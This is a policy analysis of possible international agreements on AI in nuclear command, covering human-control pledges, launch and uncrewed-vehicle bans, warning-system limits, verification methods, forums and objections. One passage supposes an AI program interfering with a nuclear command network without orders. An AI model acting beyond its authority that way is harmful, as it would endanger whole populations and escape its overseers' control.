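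The approach also has serious weaknesses. Nobody can measure how often a President would respond to a false alarm with a nuclear launch, whereas engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because power plants have thousands of them. The estimate also depends heavily on whether errors are independent, which is hard to prove, and a government that wanted a reassuring number could choose assumptions that produced it. Some people would also object to a government setting an acceptable rate of accidental nuclear war at all, though every country with nuclear weapons already accepts some risk without stating it.

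The numbers are more useful for comparing designs than as absolute measures. Even if nobody knows whether the true interval is 27,000 years or 500, analysts can use simulated false alarms to test whether a proposed change makes officers less likely to catch an error. But a risk limit used alone would permit a fully automatic launch system if its designers calculated a low enough probability of error. Nobody could check that estimate, and no officer would be in a position to doubt the alarm.

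## What could a further agreement contain, and could it be checked?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed many kinds of agreement on AI in nuclear forces, from a joint statement on human control to bans on particular weapons. Most would be easier to write than to check. An inspector could confirm that a bomber has a cockpit, and perhaps that no cable connects a warning computer to a launch console, but could not confirm that a president would question the computer's output.

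### A joint statement and a ban on automatic launch

The least demanding proposal is a joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues want such a statement because the five have so far accepted human control only as an implicit norm. Shortly before Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the Washington-based Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) suggested that Trump reaffirm the commitment to human control and move the subject to working-level talks between experts. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) also favoured reaffirming the commitment, and proposed talks on how to handle AI errors that could escalate a conflict.

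Each of the five has already published something that could go into a joint text. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have their 2022 paper. In a November 2025 white paper, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, China called it essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, by the association's director, Daryl Kimball (2026), quotes two newer statements, both made to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the President's decisions, so the Trump administration has kept the broad formula. Russia said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and that technological progress would not change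 this. The Russian passage does not name AI, but it brings Russia closer to the other four than its vote against resolution 80/23 suggests.

The five would still have to choose between the narrow formula and the broad one, which also covers warning and decision support. China is the most likely obstacle to the broad version, since it accepted only the narrow one in 2024.

Trump and Xi have since discussed military AI in general. After their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it.

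A ban on automatic launch would turn the promise into a rule about equipment. Kimball wants "firebreaks" in command systems, automatic barriers that would stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a person approves it. Nuclear-armed states could adopt them jointly or in a binding agreement. The ban would cover launch authority, and Russia's Perimeter would violate it only if the system no longer needs the officers in its bunker to launch. A host country could show inspectors a lock that two people have to turn by hand, but the inspectors could not rule out a hidden way around it.

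### Uncrewed nuclear weapons

Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They consider it achievable in the near term because, as far as anyone knows, no state operates such a system yet. The ban would cover delivery vehicles, and its wording would determine whether anyone could verify it.

Compliance with a ban on autonomous vehicles would depend on software, and an inspector looking at a Poseidon torpedo could not tell whether it follows a stored route or picks its own targets. Inspectors could check a ban on uncrewed vehicles by looking for cockpits, nuclear fittings and launch tubes. But negotiators would have to exempt ballistic and cruise missiles, which also have no crews, and accept that the ban would cover a remotely piloted bomber even if a person controlled its every move. They would probably do better to accept that drawback, because a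 ban on autonomy alone would give inspectors nothing physical to check.

Aircraft and drones that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons are harder to regulate. Su and colleagues think the ban might have to cover all of them, since a state could otherwise call its nuclear drone conventional. The United States would be unlikely to agree, because it has kept open the option of flying the B-21 without a crew. A narrower solution appeared in the SALT II treaty, which would have required visible differences, related to function, between bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles and bombers that did not. A new agreement could require uncrewed aircraft to lack the racks and wiring for nuclear bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a related argument by Hickey (2024), who concluded from the INF Treaty that future verification will depend on making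 permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart.

Russia would have to give up Poseidon and would want something in return. Putin presents the torpedo as an answer to American missile defence, so he might ask for limits on that. Trump, however, plans much larger missile defences under his "Golden Dome" plan. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists the plan among the signs that nuclear-armed states are investing more in deterrence than in cooperation.

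### Limits on AI in warning and advice

Kimball proposes keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. An AI classifier could then stay in the warning system, but a person would have to pass on its results. Kimball also proposes that governments not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or to revise them during a nuclear conflict.

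In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin argues that decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. This is more specific than requiring a "human in the loop". Giving an officer thirty seconds to confirm an alert would meet that requirement but would not give the officer the time Gryazin calls for.

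The test depends partly on how fast a state plans to fire. Gryazin therefore also supports de-alerting, which means lowering the readiness of nuclear forces so that a launch takes longer to prepare. Inspectors could check some forms of it, such as removing the warheads from a group of missiles. A de-alerting rule may therefore give leaders time to doubt a machine more reliably than a rule about machines would. But missiles without warheads are easy to destroy before anyone can use them, and in a crisis each side might rush to put its warheads back.

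Limits on AI analysis would also require the United States to give up more than a ban on automatic launch would. Kimball quotes Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of interpreting large streams of data. A promise never to let a machine launch missiles would require no changes, but a broad ban on AI analysis would force the United States to remove tools it already uses.

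### Exchanges, notices and non-interference

Other proposals would give governments more information about each other. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states publish declarations, which the UN Security Council could endorse, on how they intend to use AI, and share practices for testing it. Kimball wants them to report regularly to a standing group of government experts, and *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) adds independent audits. Such reports could cover all four uses of automation. For example, they could state whether engineers retest a classifier each time they retrain it, or whether officers see the raw sensor data, without revealing which signals the classifier ignores.

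Sharing safety methods has some precedent. Su and colleagues mention permissive action links, locks that prevent the arming or launch of a weapon without the right code. A state that helps a rival install better locks reduces the risk of an unauthorised attack on itself. Governments could also compare the results of fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use. Gryazin wants states to repeat these reviews as the technology changes and to test whether anyone could corrupt the data.

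Gryazin proposes advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems and special procedures for AI incidents. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for the same purpose, particularly between India and Pakistan. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could become one. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the kind of case it would have to handle, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the victim has minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. A message that the program acted without orders might calm the victim, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. To be believed, the sender would also have to give something up, such as by shutting the program down or handing over the data needed to remove it.

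A further agreement could also revive the Joint Data Exchange Center, which the United States and Russia agreed to build in 2000 but never built, and include China. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers at Shenzhen. Any of them could falsify the warning data it shared, but the others could regularly check that data against their own, because there are more than 200 space launches a year and each country's satellites should detect many of them. These checks would show whether a state usually shares accurate data, but not whether it would do so while launching an attack.

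Finally, states could promise not to interfere with each other's command and warning systems. Su and colleagues want to keep uncrewed vehicles from targeting nuclear infrastructure, and suggest rules of conduct modelled on the American-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). In 1988 India and Pakistan made a narrower promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and fuel plants, and they exchange lists of these every January. The promise does not cover command posts. In May 2025 an Indian missile struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

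A missile strike is easy to see, but a cyber intrusion becomes known only if the victim finds it. A spy who enters a warning network to read it also looks much like an attacker preparing to disable it, and governments would be reluctant to give up this spying.

| Proposal | What it requires or prohibits | Uses it reaches | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-power statement | People keep control over nuclear use | Launch authority; warning and decision support if the wording is broad | Only the published text |
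| Ban on automatic launch | No launch without a person's approval | Launch authority | Locks that people operate, but not a hidden bypass |
| Ban on uncrewed nuclear vehicles | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or torpedoes | Delivery vehicle | Cockpits, nuclear fittings, launch tubes, storage |
| Limits on AI in warning and advice | Separation from launch systems; no AI selection of nuclear targets | Warning, decision support | Perhaps cables, but not what the software does |
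| Exchange of doctrine and test standards | Regular reports, reviews and audits | All four | Documents and answers to questions |
| Incident notification | Prompt notice of AI incidents and some exercises | Warning, mainly | Notices that arrive, but not incidents a state hides |
| Data exchange centre | Shared data on missile launches | Warning | The data, compared with known launches |
| Non-interference | No attacks on others' command or warning systems | Warning, launch authority | Physical damage; intrusions only if the victim finds them |

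### Why missiles are easier to check than software

To verify missile treaties, inspectors relied on repeated visits to objects that are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START alone.

Inspectors could rely on a random sample of missiles. If a state secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, inspecting ten at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one violation, and inspecting twenty would have an 88% chance. The state could not easily hide the evidence in time, because removing warheads takes hours and New START restricted movements at a base once inspectors had named it.

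Random inspection fails with software because an operator can replace a forbidden program with a permitted one in minutes and switch back after the visit. Repeating the inspections would not help, since every visit would find the permitted version. The operator could also keep a copy of the forbidden program in another command post or on a memory card. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar point about data centres. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, but they would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computing.

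Even an inspector with a complete copy of a trained model might not know which signals the model would misclassify as an attack. The inspector would have to test it on many examples, and the best examples are a state's own secret recordings of missile launches.

Thorough testing would expose the host to attack. For example, an enemy that knew which signals a warning program ignores could more easily disguise an attack. Inspections that reassured the visiting government more would therefore also worry the host more. Warhead counts don't pose this problem, because knowing how many warheads a missile carries does not help an enemy disable it.

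The hardest thing to verify is whether people make the decision. Suppose inspectors see two officers at a console and a log of 500 test alerts, each of which the officers approved within four seconds. The officers may be following the machine without thinking, or all 500 alerts may have been correct and easy to judge. To tell which, inspectors would need to know which alerts were false, what information the officers had and what happens to an officer who wrongly rejects an alert. The host country could also train a crew to behave well during inspections.

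Some critics therefore reject the comparison with arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) adds that the spread of AI makes civilian and military systems harder to separate. These objections are strong against a limit on AI in general, but weaker against a rule on launch locks or uncrewed bombers, because such a rule would cover a small number of known installations and vehicles.

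### Partial checks

Several technical proposals would let a state show something about its systems without handing over the code. The simplest is physical separation. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, describes a design in which analytical AI runs on a separate network and its results reach command centres only through "data diodes", which let data travel in one direction. Human operators would have to handle the results, and launch would require two mechanical keys.

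An inspector could, in principle, trace the cables to check the separation, but would have to enter a command post, might miss a radio link and would learn only how the equipment was set up that day. Separation also does not prevent false alarms, because a data diode transmits wrong information as readily as right. It only ensures that any response to an alarm has to go through a person, who may just copy what the screen shows.

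Digital fingerprints could show whether a program has changed. A standard calculation turns the whole file into a short code, the fingerprint, which changes if even one character is altered. A state could give its partners the fingerprint of an approved program and let them recompute it on later visits. The method does not reveal the program's code, but it also does not show what the program does or whether the computer is running the file whose fingerprint it reports.

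Cryptographic proofs would go further. They can show that a particular output came from a particular model without revealing the model, but they take a lot of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which proving a single inference by a 13-billion-parameter language model took 803 seconds, more than thirteen minutes. A President facing a submarine attack might have to decide by minute eight. A warning classifier could be much smaller and its proof much faster, and auditors could in any case check the proof afterwards. But the proof would not show that the officers saw that output or that they had no other model.

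Another idea is to monitor computer chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports an argument by Baker (2023) that verifying AI could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. This approach suits agreements on very large AI models, which need data centres that are hard to hide, but it suits nuclear command badly because a model that classifies heat signals may need only a few chips. Chips with built-in controls are probably several years away, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*. No state would willingly put a rival's monitoring device in its launch system either.

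Work on dismantling warheads suggests a different approach. Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design, so British and Norwegian engineers built a device that measures radiation internally and displays only whether the object passes. A similar device might run a classifier on recorded signals that both sides chose and display only whether the classifier's false alarms stayed below an agreed limit. Both governments would have to trust the device, and repeated tests could gradually reveal the classifier's weaknesses. The result would also apply only to the classifier the host supplied.

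Insiders may reveal more than any of these methods. Outsiders learned how Perimeter worked largely because former Soviet officers talked about it. A government planning to break a promise would risk exposure by the engineers and officers who knew, although it might be years before one of them spoke.

### The choice of forum

No existing forum combines the right members, a workable decision rule and a mandate on nuclear command.

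| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | How it decides | What it can discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Eight, without North Korea | Consensus in practice | Conventional weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences | The five recognised by the treaty | Consensus | Disarmament, non-proliferation and nuclear energy, which can include AI in command |
| Five-power process | The same five | All five must agree | Whatever the five choose |
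| US–China talks | Two | Both must agree | AI risks and incidents; no public mandate on nuclear command |
| US–Russia talks | Two | Both must agree | No formal talks under way; the 1971 accidents agreement permits consultations |
| General Assembly | All nine | Vote, which produces a recommendation | AI in nuclear command |
| Separate treaty | Those that join | Negotiators choose | Negotiators choose |

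The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are occupied until 2028 with its mandate on autonomous weapons, and the convention could at most restrict conventional attacks on nuclear forces. States can raise the subject at Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences, but those conferences have a poor record. Kimball reports that in 2026 the five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations.

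The five-power process, in which the nuclear-weapon states meet by themselves, is the natural place for a joint statement. Experts from the five states held an online roundtable on AI and nuclear weapons in June 2024, and Gryazin wants the governments to adopt a common agenda on human control, incidents and the treatment of AI-generated warnings. The process excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so Su and colleagues see a role for looser gatherings with wider membership, such as the summits on responsible military AI, whose 2024 blueprint Pakistan endorsed. They consider a new forum on AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic for now.

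Talks between two governments can move faster. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the new US–China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures without enforcement or verification. Incident notices would fit within those measures. Washington and Moscow could use the consultations that their 1971 agreement permits to discuss whether its duties cover AI.

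In all these talks, an AI rule on human control has an advantage over missile limits because it needs no agreement about numbers. Kang reports that China insists the United States and Russia cut their much larger arsenals before it accepts limits on its own. This may be one reason to share Perry World House's view that there might be more room for cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear subjects.

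A separate treaty would avoid the limits of the existing forums. In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Negotiators would have to define "reckless", since every government would describe its own integration as careful. The treaty would also need nuclear-armed states to join, and none has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

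The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 could be a model for how to start. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom settled the text in under two weeks and then opened it to all countries. France and China stayed out, but more than a hundred others joined. The three governments did not need inspectors because they could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from a distance. Of the possible limits on autonomy, a ban on uncrewed nuclear vehicles comes closest to being verifiable without inspectors, while limits on AI advice are nowhere near verifiable in that way.

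### Objections and replies

Governments say they cannot discuss command systems without helping their enemies. That is a good reason to refuse inspection of authentication software, but a weaker reason to refuse to state a rule. The United States has publicly promised to keep a human in the loop without revealing how any console works. Gryazin also accepts the need for secrecy, and wants European states to discuss AI in conventional exercises and incidents but not to seek disclosure of sensitive nuclear systems.

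Distrust is harder to address. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China is behind in important areas of AI and would gain by slowing everyone else down. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on promises. It has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Even a right to inspect may go unused. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that no state has ever carried out a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

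How much this matters depends on what a state would gain by cheating. Hiding missiles would give it more of them in a war. It would gain little by secretly letting a machine launch its missiles, because a secret threat deters nobody, and it would bear much of the risk of a false alarm itself. States therefore have some reason to keep a promise not to do this, even without checks. Breaking a promise not to use AI in warning, however, might gain a state valuable minutes, and its rivals would have good reason to suspect it of doing so.

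Some states also want their enemies to be unsure about automatic retaliation, as North Korea's 2022 law shows. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that such a system reduces the pressure on leaders to launch on a doubtful warning, because they know that retaliation will follow even if they die. A ban could remove that reassurance, but officers with authority to act after the leaders' deaths would also provide it. A state could keep those officers' identities and locations secret while promising that people will make the decision.

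According to Su and colleagues, officials from governments without nuclear weapons raised a different concern in closed meetings, that a principle of human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. This concern led to the removal of the nuclear sentence from the American political declaration of 2023. The wording of the 2024 blueprint shows that drafters can address it and still keep the principle.

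Pledges may also be easy to make because they change nothing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi agreed so readily in 2024 because neither would have let AI decide on a launch. That is probably true of those two leaders, but Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, and a later government facing a faster threat might do the same. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi, treats the agreement as only a starting point.

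Unverified promises have sometimes changed what governments do. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The United States removed thousands of warheads from ships and foreign bases. Russia also withdrew many, though American officials later doubted that it had kept all its promises. Satellites and ordinary intelligence could detect some of those withdrawals, but not a change in warning software.

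A pledge on AI would therefore have most of its effect inside the government that made it. Engineers would have a requirement to design for, and legislators and auditors with security clearance would have a standard to apply. That works only if the pledge is specific. An auditor can check whether officers always see the raw sensor data before an alert goes to the President, but would have no clear way to check a pledge of "human control".
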